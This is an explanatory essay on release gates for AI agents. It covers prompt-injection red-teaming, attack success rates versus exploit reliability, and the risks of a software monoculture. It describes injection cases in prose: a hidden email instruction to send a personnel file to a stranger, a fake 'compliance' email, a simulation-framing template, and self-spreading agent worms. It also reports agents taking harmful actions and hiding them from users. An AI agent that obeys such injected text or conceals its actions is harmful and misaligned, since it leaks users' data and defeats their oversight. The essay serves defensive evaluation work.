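# When a Failed Adversarial Test Should Block the Release of an AI Agent

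## What a release gate is and what an adversarial test shows

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can send email, run code or buy things as well as write text. Before releasing one, a careful developer has people or other AI models try to make it do things it must not do. This is called an adversarial test, or red teaming. A release gate is a point in the release process that the agent may pass only if it meets stated conditions.

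Testers who try hard usually find an attack that works. Requiring zero successful attacks would therefore block almost every release, but a release gate serves no purpose if no finding can block a release. Someone has to judge which findings should block a release, and that judgement depends on understanding what an adversarial test measures, which is less obvious than it seems from the reported percentages.

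Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, define agents more fully as systems that hold a goal over time, perceive their environment, plan over several steps and act through tools. Because agents have tools, an attack that makes a chatbot produce misleading text can make an agent run code or leak files.

### A message the assistant should not obey

Suppose an email assistant can read, search and send messages for its user, and she asks it to summarise the morning's mail. One message, from a stranger, contains instructions for the assistant, perhaps in white text on a white background, to find a certain personnel file and send it to an outside address. If the assistant complies, the user still gets a good summary, but the file has left the company. The attacker needed no password, because the assistant used access that the user had granted.

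That paragraph is a prompt injection, meaning text written to make an agent follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is direct when the attacker types it into the agent's input, as a customer might with a shop's refund assistant. It is indirect when it sits in material the agent reads while working, such as a web page or an email. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) gave an early account of indirect injection and demonstrated it on systems including Bing Chat. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) prefers the term "agent hijacking", which it uses in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

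Such messages already turn up in real mail. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that meant a crafted email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Mascellino's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda has found phishing emails built to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the case closest to the email assistant, a working attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers had sent to the company. The attack was a bland office email about a restructuring, which told the assistant that it had full authorisation to pass an employee's name and address to a "compliance" system.

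### One stream of text

A human secretary would know that a stranger has no authority to give orders. This is harder for the model to recognize because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the emails all reach it as a single sequence of tokens (word fragments).

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Engineers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, which fixes which part is command and which part is data. The database engine then keeps the two apart whatever the text contains. Language models have no such mechanism, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection.

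Developers label each passage to show whether it came from the user, a tool or the model itself, and they train the model to give these sources different authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how strongly these labels affect the model's internal representation of a passage's source. They put different labels on identical passages and trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied the classifiers to a short conversation about gardening and found that writing style outweighed the labels. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the researchers labelled the entire conversation as user text.

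Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers showed the least of this confusion to 70% where they showed the most. This is only a correlation, but a separate experiment suggests that style is a cause. When the researchers rewrote injected text to keep its argument but remove its imitated style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. If a stranger's message sounds like the user, the email assistant may treat it as having some of the user's authority.

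Could better training close the gap entirely? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it cannot. Suppose a piece of the model's internal state is equally likely to come from trusted or untrusted text. The best possible guess about its origin is then wrong with probability

½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 (the two kinds of text look identical inside the model) to 1 (they never overlap). With an illustrative TV of 0.98, one guess in a hundred is wrong. The error reaches zero only if there is no overlap at all.

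This preprint's conclusion depends on that overlap. The preprint proves the overlap for the first step of processing, where the word "send" gets the same numerical representation whoever wrote it, but assumes it for the deeper layers, where context has mixed in. The result is a conditional argument against guarantees, and it does not estimate how often a particular model will fail. It also does not cover systems in which something other than the model authorises the action. For example, a mail software rule that blocks personnel files from leaving the company works the same way whatever the model outputs.

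### What a test records, and what it cannot prove

An adversarial test of an agent produces a record of each attempt, whether it succeeded, and what the agent did. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which the security firm Gray Swan collected 85 recorded agent runs from coding and personal-assistant work. In each run, the firm picked a place where an outsider could reasonably insert text and set an objective that the agent could accomplish in one turn. An automated attacker named Shade wrote the injection. The testers then replayed the run from that point and counted the attack as successful if the agent accomplished the objective. For the email assistant, the equivalent record would list every malicious message, whether the assistant sent anything in response, and, if so, to whom and with what attachments.

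A published attack success rate can understate how often an agent does harm. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public attack competition. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid this from the user in its final answer. An agent that leaked a file and then admitted it would usually have counted as resisting the attack. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 carried out the harmful action 1% to 3% of the time, while the published success rate for Opus 4.5 was 0.5%. For a release decision, the record of harmful actions is more useful than the count of successes, because the file is leaked whether or not the agent admits it.

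The scoring method can change the result even more. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) examines attacks that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. It reports that simply repeating a forbidden question appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the check looked only for refusal phrases, but 50% of the time when a language model graded the answers.

A clean test record cannot prove that no successful attack exists, because the attackers tried only what they thought of in the time they had. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios, which is a very good result. Even if those were 129 independent trials, zero successes would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as about 2.3%. In a more general test by Gray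 Swan, the success rate against the same model was 2.0% after 15 attempts. Real attackers also do not draw their messages at random from the testers' collection. Ye and colleagues suspect that current defences work largely by recognising familiar attacks. If so, a clean result on familiar attacks is weak evidence that the agent would resist a new one.

A test can also make an agent look more vulnerable than it would be in use. The competition's attackers could see the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A stranger writing to the email assistant would have to guess much of that. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as a measure of a deployed product's security.

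### Attack success rate and exploit reliability

The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts in a given test, but evaluators can choose which attempts to count. The competition's participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging after seeing how the agent had responded, and succeeded with 8,648. Dziemian and colleagues divide by all attempts, which gives 3.2%. Dividing by submissions would give 12.8%.

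The attack success rate also depends on the test set-up, so one model can have several correct rates. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, in browser use against its own automated attacker, which had 100 attempts per environment. The rate was 8.0%, and it was 1.4% once Anthropic had added its improved safeguards. In the competition, the same model's rate was 0.5%.

An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported figures from the system card (the developer's published test results) for the later Claude Opus 4.6. Without safeguards, a single attempt against an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, it stayed at zero throughout. If every attempt had been an independent 17.8% chance,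 the attackers would have reached 78.6% after about eight tries. They needed far more, which suggests that attacks succeeded almost at once in some scenarios and never succeeded within 200 attempts in others, so the average describes neither group well.

An exploit is a successful attack that the attacker can repeat. Exploit reliability is how often a particular exploit works, and it can be high even when the attack success rate is low. Suppose testers send the email assistant 100 different malicious messages and it resists 99, so the attack success rate is 1%. They then send the message that worked 20 more times, each time to a fresh copy of the assistant with the same task. It works 10 times, so its reliability is 50%.

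The two figures are consistent because the 1% is an average over all the messages the testers tried, while the 50% is the success rate of the one message that worked. An attacker who has found that message doesn't need the other 99. If repeated uses are independent, two give a 75% chance of at least one success, and five give 97%.

Measurements show the same gap. In the competition, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 1.0% of attempts. But when Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of the successful attacks on the same models, those against the Claude and GPT families worked again at least half the time. The restructuring email that OpenAI described also worked 50% of the time in testing, when the user had asked for deep research into the day's emails about a new-employee process. The figure might have been quite different with another request, so a reliability figure should always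 be reported with the task the agent was doing.

Finding an exploit once does not show that it is reliable, because the first success may have been luck. An earlier CAISI post on evaluating hijacking recommended testing attacks over several attempts for more realistic results. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) similarly criticizes research on attacks that bypass refusals because the standard protocol treats a prompt that works once in ten tries the same as one that works every time. The paper mentions prompts that worked in only five of ten attempts on reuse. Its headline finding is a fall of up to 30 percentage points when an attack must succeed repeatedly, but the fall vanished when the researchers made the automated judge deterministic. The fall therefore reflects inconsistent judging of the answers and is little evidence of how reliable the attacks were.

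### The gate

Release gates came to AI from ordinary software development. In continuous integration, programmers merge changes frequently, a server automatically tests each change, and a failed test can block the merge or the release. Most of those tests give the same result every time, but an agent's output varies from run to run. The same malicious email can fail on one run and succeed on the next, so a single pass is weaker evidence that the agent will resist the attack.

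After a red-team report, someone still has to decide whether the risk is acceptable and whether there are measures to reduce it (Bousetouane, 2026, *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*). Bousetouane's own proposal, which his company has built into a tool, shows one way to write down the conditions for release. It scores an agent from 0 to 100 on its behaviour under test, the quality of its instructions and context, its compliance with rules, and the organisation's control over it, then combines the scores by a geometric mean. Illustrative scores of 90, 90, 90 and 40 give about 73, compared with an ordinary average of 77.5, so the agent would still pass a threshold of 70. Bousetouane therefore adds hard blocks, which cap the final score below the threshold if there is a critical safety failure or a breach in the use of tools. The cap matters more than the particular formula because it prevents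 high scores elsewhere from offsetting a failure such as the theft of a personnel file.

AI developers use gates for two different purposes. A capability gate concerns what a model could help someone do, such as build a biological weapon or break into a network, and the person who might cause harm is often the user. A product security gate concerns whether an outsider can turn a product against the people who rely on it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 covers both, citing the company's framework for dangerous capabilities and reporting tests of prompt injection.

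Passing one gate is little evidence of passing the other. A small model that cannot write malware would pass a capability gate, but it may still forward the personnel file and so fail a security gate. The remedies also differ. Removing the email assistant's ability to send messages would stop this particular theft without changing the underlying model's capabilities. The two gates overlap when a developer releases a highly capable model behind safeguards, because the case for release then depends partly on how well those safeguards withstand attack.

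## Why one working attack can reach many users

An attacker who finds a message that makes one customer's email assistant leak a file can send it to every other customer's assistant. The message may also work on them because they run the same model with much the same instructions. The harm depends on how many people use the agent, how many of their agents read the message, and how often it works.

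### The expected number of compromises

Multiplying these quantities gives the average number of agents that an attack will compromise:

expected compromises = users × share exposed × exploit reliability

The share exposed is the fraction of users whose agents read the attacker's text during a task in which the attack could work. For example, it excludes users whose agents never open the malicious email.

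Suppose that 0.1% of users have an agent that reads the malicious text, and that the exploit works 11.2% of the time. The 0.1% is illustrative, while 11.2% is a success rate that Anthropic reported for attacks on an early browser agent. With 1,000 users, one agent reads the text and the expected number of compromises is about 0.1, so the attack will most likely harm nobody. With a million users, 1,000 agents read it and the attack compromises 112 of them on average, even though the agent is no less secure.

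An adversarial test can estimate only an exploit's reliability. (The 11.2% is an average over many attacks, so a well-chosen exploit could succeed more often.) The developer knows roughly how many users there will be, but exposure is hard to estimate because it depends on the attacker's plans. Two exploits with the same measured reliability can do very different amounts of harm. A message that works only if it names a particular personnel file may threaten one company, while a message that works in any inbox can be sent to a purchased list of addresses. If the second message reached 10% of a million users and worked half the time, it would compromise 50,000 agents.

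### Independent flaws and a shared flaw

The formula gives an average, and very different risks can have the same average. For example, a million copies of an agent might each have a 0.1% chance of having a flaw that an attacker will exploit.

If each of the million copies independently has a 0.1% chance of having the flaw, the attacker compromises about 1,000 of them. The standard deviation is about 32, so the number will almost always fall between 900 and 1,100. If the copies instead all have the flaw or all lack it, there is a 99.9% chance that the attacker compromises none and a 0.1% chance that the attacker compromises all million. The average is still 1,000, but a support team prepared for 1,000 cases would almost certainly have nothing to do, with a small chance of being overwhelmed by a million cases.

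A weakness in an agent's model is closer to the second case. It is a shared flaw, because every copy of the agent runs the same model and software. Breaking one copy in a laboratory is therefore evidence about every copy that customers will use, whereas it would reveal little about the others if flaws were independent. So one repeatable exploit can matter more than its small share of the test attempts would suggest.

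Copies of an agent differ slightly in practice because their owners connect different tools and grant different permissions. *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010) makes this point about ordinary computers. The particularly virulent Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Many of the others had updated antivirus software or were on locked-down networks. Such differences reduce the share exposed or the reliability in the formula. They may help less when a developer hosts an assistant centrally and most customers keep its default settings.

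### How repeated attempts add up

An attacker can also try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

In the competition described in the previous section, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 had an overall success rate of 0.5%. At that rate (p = 0.5%), 100 attempts give a 39% chance of at least one success, and 1,000 attempts give a 99% chance.

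The same formula applies to an organisation in which one compromise can cause serious damage. Geer used it in *monoculture on the back of the envelope* for computer infections that spread through a company once they get inside. A company with 5,000 employees has an even chance of infection when each employee's risk is only about 1 in 7,200. With 100,000 employees, a risk of 1 in 144,000 each is enough to give the same chance. A similar calculation applies to a company that gives every employee an email assistant, if any one of the assistants can open the personnel files.

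Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the chance of success. Success rates seem to differ greatly between tasks, based on the Claude Opus 4.6 figures in the previous section. Suppose attacks succeed 5% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average is again 0.5%, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts in one randomly chosen scenario has about a 10% chance of success, far below the formula's 39%, and making 1,000 attempts barely improves it. The competition results show some of this unevenness, as participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. To account for such differences, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each harmful request its own success probability when estimating the result of many trials from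 a few.

Learning has the opposite effect, because an adaptive attacker changes the attack after seeing how the agent responds. The hundredth attempt may be much better than the first. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate throughout the competition, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks. The success rate against several models rose sharply after a few thousand attempts, possibly because someone had found an effective strategy and reused it.

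### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

A small test may produce no successes, which leaves no obvious value of p to put in the formula. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) showed how to estimate the risk anyway. A prompt that fails once may still work on one try in a thousand. They call the chance that a prompt works on a single try its elicitation probability, and they measure it by sampling many answers or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to a particular answer.

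If n prompts arrive after release with elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

This is the earlier formula with a separate probability for each attempt. Much of the total usually comes from the few most effective prompts, and a million prompts will include more effective ones than a test of a thousand. The method therefore measures how quickly the highest probabilities rise as the sample grows, and extrapolates that trend to larger samples.

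Suppose the top 1 in 100 test prompts each succeed at least once in 10,000 tries (10⁻⁴), and the top 1 in 1,000 at least once in 1,000 tries (10⁻³). The exponent has shrunk in size from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The top 1 in 10,000 should then succeed at a rate of at least 10^(−2.25), or about 0.6%, and the top 1 in 100,000 at about 2%. A developer who saw no failures in the test could still expect some after release.

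Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, generating 100,000 prompts per substance to compare forecasts with actual results. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts for the single most effective prompt were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

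A factor of ten is a wide margin (it would turn 112 compromises into anything from 11 to 1,120), but it is more informative than a test result of zero. The combined risk could also be high even when no single prompt worked often. This finding is more worrying for anyone who relies on red-teaming, because an agent may fail regularly in use even though testers never found a reliable exploit.

The forecasts assume that prompts after release come from the same source as the test prompts. An attacker who keeps rewriting a message until it works violates that assumption, and Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt. The method is better suited to estimating failures in ordinary traffic or in routine, unsophisticated abuse.

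### What determined attackers achieved

The best public evidence about determined attackers comes from two competitions that Gray Swan ran with government institutes and AI developers. Participants attacked agents in simulated settings for prize money, without knowing which model they were attacking. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the earlier competition, and Dziemian and colleagues report the later one.

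| | Published 2025 | Published 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | about 272,000 |
| Successes | over 60,000 | 8,648 |
| Type of injection | direct and indirect | indirect only |
| What counted as a success | the agent broke its stated policy | the agent did the harmful action and, in most scenarios, hid it from the user |

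In the 2025 competition, each agent had rules to follow. A medical clerk, for example, could look up only the current patient's records. Participants made every model break its rules in every type of scenario. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. This is a concern for the email assistant, which reads text from strangers.

The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. A single attack caused a violation in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. Within 10 to 100 attacks per scenario, most agents broke their rules in nearly every scenario. These attacks had already worked at least once, so the results apply to an attacker with a good collection of working attacks. A beginner writing messages from scratch would probably need many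 more attempts.

The 2026 competition found larger differences between models. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which participants broke in all 37 main scenarios. More capable models were not reliably more secure. The correlation between attack success rate and performance on a difficult science test was weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant. Dziemian and colleagues think a model's family and training matter more. If so, a developer whose agent fails a test can't count on a more capable model to fix the problem.

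The 2026 competition required concealment in most scenarios, used different tasks, and counted attempts differently, so its lower rates should not be read as progress since 2025. In both competitions, participants chose where to spend their effort, so some models and scenarios received more attention than others. In 2026, a few skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results, and most of the models ran with their extended reasoning switched off, which may have made them weaker. The 2026 attackers also had the inside knowledge described in the previous section, but they had to succeed in a single turn, whereas a real attacker might build up to the harmful request over several messages.

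Developers have since replaced many of the models in both competitions. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on the 2025 results, Zou (2025) was alarmed by how often agents failed but said that some recent models were making great progress. The exact rates are therefore out of date, but the evidence on how attacks spread from one model or task to another is likely to stay relevant for longer.

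### How an attack gets from one agent to many

An attacker can put an injection on a web page once and wait for agents to read it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a malicious site that tried to make visiting agents send money. Researchers at the security firm Zscaler sent their own agent to the site with 26 different models, and it made the payment when using four of them. People whose agents used one of those four models might have faced a much higher risk than people using the other 22, who perhaps faced almost none, so it would be misleading to describe this as a 15% risk for everyone.

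Google's researchers searched a public archive of web pages for known prompt injection patterns. As SecurityWeek reports, they found pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, text meant to improve search rankings, and some malicious attacks. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as finding that the malicious category grew 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though most of the people writing the injections seemed to be individuals experimenting or playing pranks. A search for known patterns will miss new ones, so the results are evidence that people are trying the method, but not a reliable count of them.

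An attacker can also reuse most of a successful message and change only the action it asks for. Dziemian and colleagues looked for this by grouping successful attacks whose text was very similar. The largest group contained 63 attacks from one participant, all telling the model that it was inside a simulation with special controls. Together, these attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

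The 63 successes can cover at most a third of the 189 combinations of 21 scenarios and nine models. Still, an attacker could use one idea against email, coding and shopping agents without starting again each time. In the 2025 competition, a template with a replaceable request worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. A template exposes a larger share of a developer's users because the attacker can adapt it to whatever task each user's agent is doing.

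**Transfer to other models.** An attack transfers when it also works on a model or task it wasn't written for. To measure transfer between models, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on the competition's models and two others. The success rate was 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% against Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

How well an attack transferred depended heavily on which model it had already beaten. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model, but none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI notes the same pattern, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also found it in 2025, along with similar weaknesses among models from the same developer.

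Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that beat well-defended models must exploit something fundamental about how models follow instructions. Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation, which is that most attacks work on weak models, including good attacks. The figures may also be too high, because participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for others before submitting it. But 44% is high enough that this possible inflation hardly changes the conclusion. An exploit that testers find in a well-defended agent may also put other companies' customers at risk, and the developer's own user count doesn't include them.

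**Self-spreading messages.** An attacker could inject instructions for the email assistant to forward the malicious message to the user's contacts. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) summarises two earlier demonstrations. Morris II used text that made AI applications reproduce it and pass it on, and Prompt Infection spread instructions directly between agents that exchanged messages.

Here the expected-compromise formula is no longer enough, because each success creates new exposure. What matters is how many further assistants each compromised assistant compromises:

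recipients × share of recipients using a vulnerable agent × reliability

As an illustration, assume that each compromised assistant sends the attack to 20 recipients and that the attack works 50% of the time on the assistant it targets. If 5% of recipients use that assistant, each compromise leads to an average of 0.5 more, and the attack dies out. If 20% use it, each compromise leads to 2 more, so each round is twice as large as the last and the tenth compromises about 1,000 assistants. The tipping point is 10%. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, similarly explained that a computer virus is more likely to infect a new machine if a large fraction of machines run the targeted product.

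The demonstrations show that self-spreading messages are feasible in the systems the researchers built, but not how far one would travel through real email, where spam filters and confirmation prompts could reduce every term in the product. A tester who finds an exploit in an agent that can send messages should still check whether the agent can be made to pass the exploit on.

### The argument about monoculture

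Security researchers were arguing about shared flaws long before language models. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned that the dominance of Microsoft Windows had created a monoculture, a farming term for planting a single crop. By their figures, Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Worms such as Slammer spread quickly because nearly all computers had the same vulnerabilities, so the worms needed little information about their targets.

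Geer and colleagues distinguish redundancy from diversity. A backup computer protects against random breakdowns, but not against an attack that works on both machines. Similarly, keeping a second copy of an email assistant in reserve doesn't protect a company against an injection that works on the first.

Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, was more doubtful by 2010 that using different systems would help. Running two systems requires more expertise, and two add little diversity compared with the hundreds of varieties a crop may have in nature. An attacker may also need to break only the weakest system. If a company gives half its staff a different assistant, one exploit may reach only half as many people. But if both assistants can open the personnel files, an attacker could steal them by exploiting either one.

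Different AI models may also share the same weaknesses. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that developers train many smaller models on the outputs of larger ones, which can pass on the same defects. It adds that existing robustness tests cannot distinguish a set of models with shared weaknesses from one whose weaknesses differ. The transfer results from the competitions are consistent with this concern.

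Uniformity also has security advantages. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reports on a workshop about the US Air Force's plan to run nearly identical software on all its desktop computers. The participants believed that attackers probably got in most often through configuration mistakes, and that a single configuration maintained by experts would prevent many of those mistakes. The same uniformity would make a flaw in the software itself more damaging, so they proposed that each machine randomly rearrange details such as its memory layout. The software would still do the same job, but an attack written for one layout would usually crash on another. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, concluded that a monoculture with this sort of automated diversity was "a very sensible defense".

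Only part of this carries over to AI agents. A developer can set cautious permissions once for every customer. But a prompt injection works through what the text says and how it sounds, and there is no obvious equivalent of a memory layout to randomize. Because a model's output is random, an exploit may fail on some copies, but the attacker can send it again.

Economists and philosophers have a related debate about algorithms used for decisions such as hiring. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, argue that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall even if nothing unexpected goes wrong. Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, worry that the same people will be rejected everywhere. However, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether monoculture makes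 such systematic exclusion more likely and objects to settling the question by a quick analogy with crops. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in one model of a hiring market.

These criticisms do less to weaken the concern about prompt injection, because an attacker looks for the shared mistake on purpose and then seeks out the people it affects. An employer's algorithm may make the same mistake everywhere by accident, and the total harm then depends on how often that happens and what other options the applicants have. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* comes closest to the concern about attackers when it discusses the worry that a single algorithm can make it too easy for people to game the system.

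### Repairs and benefits also scale

Uniformity also helps the defender after an attack begins. A developer that hosts an agent centrally can change its instructions, block a message or remove a tool for every customer at once. Suppose the 112 compromises in the earlier example would occur evenly over 30 days. Repairing the agent after three days would prevent about 101 of them. The benefit depends on how quickly the developer detects and repairs the problem, and on the type of harm, because a repair can't bring back a file that has already left the company.

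Geer thought there were two coherent responses to monoculture. One is to accept it and use the uniformity to manage risk consistently, and the other is to avoid it so that some systems survive any attack. A developer who releases one agent to many customers has in effect chosen to accept it. That choice is easier to defend if the developer can find out about an attack and act on it. If customers run their own copies and update them months later, they remain vulnerable long after the developer has fixed the flaw.

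A more basic objection is that benefits also grow with the number of users. Suppose an agent is worth $5 a month to each user and a compromise costs $10,000. If 0.1% of users are exposed to an attack each month and it succeeds 11.2% of the time, the expected loss is $1.12 per user. The net benefit is then $3.88 per user, whether there are 1,000 users or a million. On these numbers, having more users is a reason to release the agent. Anyone who objects that 112 of a million users will be compromised each month would also need to count what the other 999,888 gain.

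The objection correctly rules out using the number of victims alone as a reason to block a release, but it assumes that the risk per user stays the same as the product grows. That risk may rise because of what Freedom to Tinker calls the "monoculture penalty", which means that more people attack common products because they are more attractive targets. If popularity raised the share exposed from 0.1% to 0.5%, the expected loss would be $5.60 per user, and the average user would be better off without the agent.

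The average also doesn't distinguish independent flaws from shared ones. At $10,000 each, 1,000 compromises cost $10 million, which a large developer could plan for and perhaps compensate. A 0.1% chance of a million compromises has the same average cost, but the loss would be $10 billion if it happened. Some of that loss would fall on people who never chose to use the agent, such as an employee whose personnel file a colleague's email assistant sent to a stranger.

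## The case for withholding release, and the objections

Suppose testers find a message that makes the email assistant send a personnel file to a stranger about half the time. The argument for withholding the release has five premises:

1. The developer knows about the failure.
2. Other people can find it too.
3. Every copy of the agent has it.
4. The people it would harm can neither see it nor consent to it.
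5. Waiting for a repair costs less than the expected harm of releasing now.

If all five are true, a developer who releases the assistant exposes other people to a harm worse than the burden of preventing it. Under this argument, the developer has to deal with a particular failure before release, but doesn't have to make the agent perfect.

A developer knows about a failure, in the relevant sense, only when it knows that the attack is repeatable. Every large release probably has undiscovered flaws, and a developer can do little about those except keep testing. Once testers know that a message works repeatedly, the developer has a specific problem it can fix.

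### How often different people find the same flaw

An exploit can cause harm only if someone other than the testers finds it. Researchers have studied how likely flaws in ordinary software are to be rediscovered, because governments sometimes keep a flaw secret for their own use instead of reporting it for repair. Secrecy is riskier if criminals are likely to find the same flaw.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, examined more than 200 exploits that a private group had collected over 14 years. The exploits used zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws with no public fix. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted duplicate reports of 2,679 mostly serious flaws in Chrome, Android, Firefox and OpenSSL, and found that 12.7% of the flaws had independent reports from at least two parties.

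| Flaws studied | Time since first discovery or report | Share that others also found |
|---|---|---|
| Private exploits (Ablon and Bogart) | 90 days | 0.87% |
| Private exploits | one year | 5.76% |
| Chrome (Herr and colleagues) | one month | 6.9% |
| Chrome | one year | 10.2% |
| Android | one month | 13.9% |
| Android | one year | 21.9% |

Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who build private exploits look for different flaws and use different methods from people who report flaws publicly. That may explain the lower rediscovery rates in their data. Rediscovery rates may also vary with severity. Bugcrowd, a company that connects businesses with people who hunt for flaws, told Herr and colleagues that the rate was 16.9% for its most severe category and 28.1% for the next.

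Both studies probably miss many rediscoveries. Healey of Columbia University pointed out that the RAND study counted only discoveries that became public (The Intercept, 2017). Critics of government secrecy worry more about flaws that criminals and other governments find and keep to themselves. The duplicate reports miss these too, because attackers have no reason to report a flaw, and even honest finders usually stop reporting once a fix is out.

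Since 2017, AI tools have probably raised the rates at which different people find the same flaw. *Significant raise of reports* (wtarreau, 2026) says that on the Linux kernel's security list, two people now find the same bug every day, which "never happened before". Linux's creator, according to Heise's *Linus Torvalds*, considers a flaw found with an AI tool "by definition not a secret", because someone else can find it the same way. But a contributor to oss-security's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) had reported about a dozen flaws to one major project and had not heard that any was a duplicate.

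Controlled tests suggest that rediscovery is common but takes several tries. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three models three attempts at each of six bugs linked to Anthropic's Mythos model. GPT-5.5 found three, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. *HoF-Bench* (2026) reports that other models could rediscover most of the AI-found flaws it tested, though no single run found most of them. Repeating the scan helped, and spreading the same number of scans across different models helped more. *HoF-Bench* gave the models the files containing the flaws, which made the search easier than a real one.

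### Whether this carries over to plain language

It is fairly easy to tell whether two people have found the same software flaw, because a flaw is a particular mistake in particular code. Prompt injection exploits are harder to match, because thousands of wordings may exploit the same weakness. Two attackers are unlikely to write the same email, but both may think of pretending to be the compliance department. The rediscovery rate therefore depends on whether one counts exact wordings, reusable templates or general ideas.

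The 2026 competition provides a little evidence about templates. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of near-identical attacks that each worked in at least three scenarios. Four of the groups each came from a single participant, and nine participants contributed to the fifth. The share of groups with more than one contributor, one in five, is not far from the Android rate, but five groups are far too few to estimate a rate, and the nine participants may have learned the same technique elsewhere.

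General ideas were much more common. The researchers sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, and the most successful one, which imitates the model's own reasoning, appeared in 13,878 entries. Some participants used one strategy repeatedly, so this number doesn't measure how many people thought of it independently. Still, a developer whose agent was vulnerable to that strategy could hardly expect it to stay secret.

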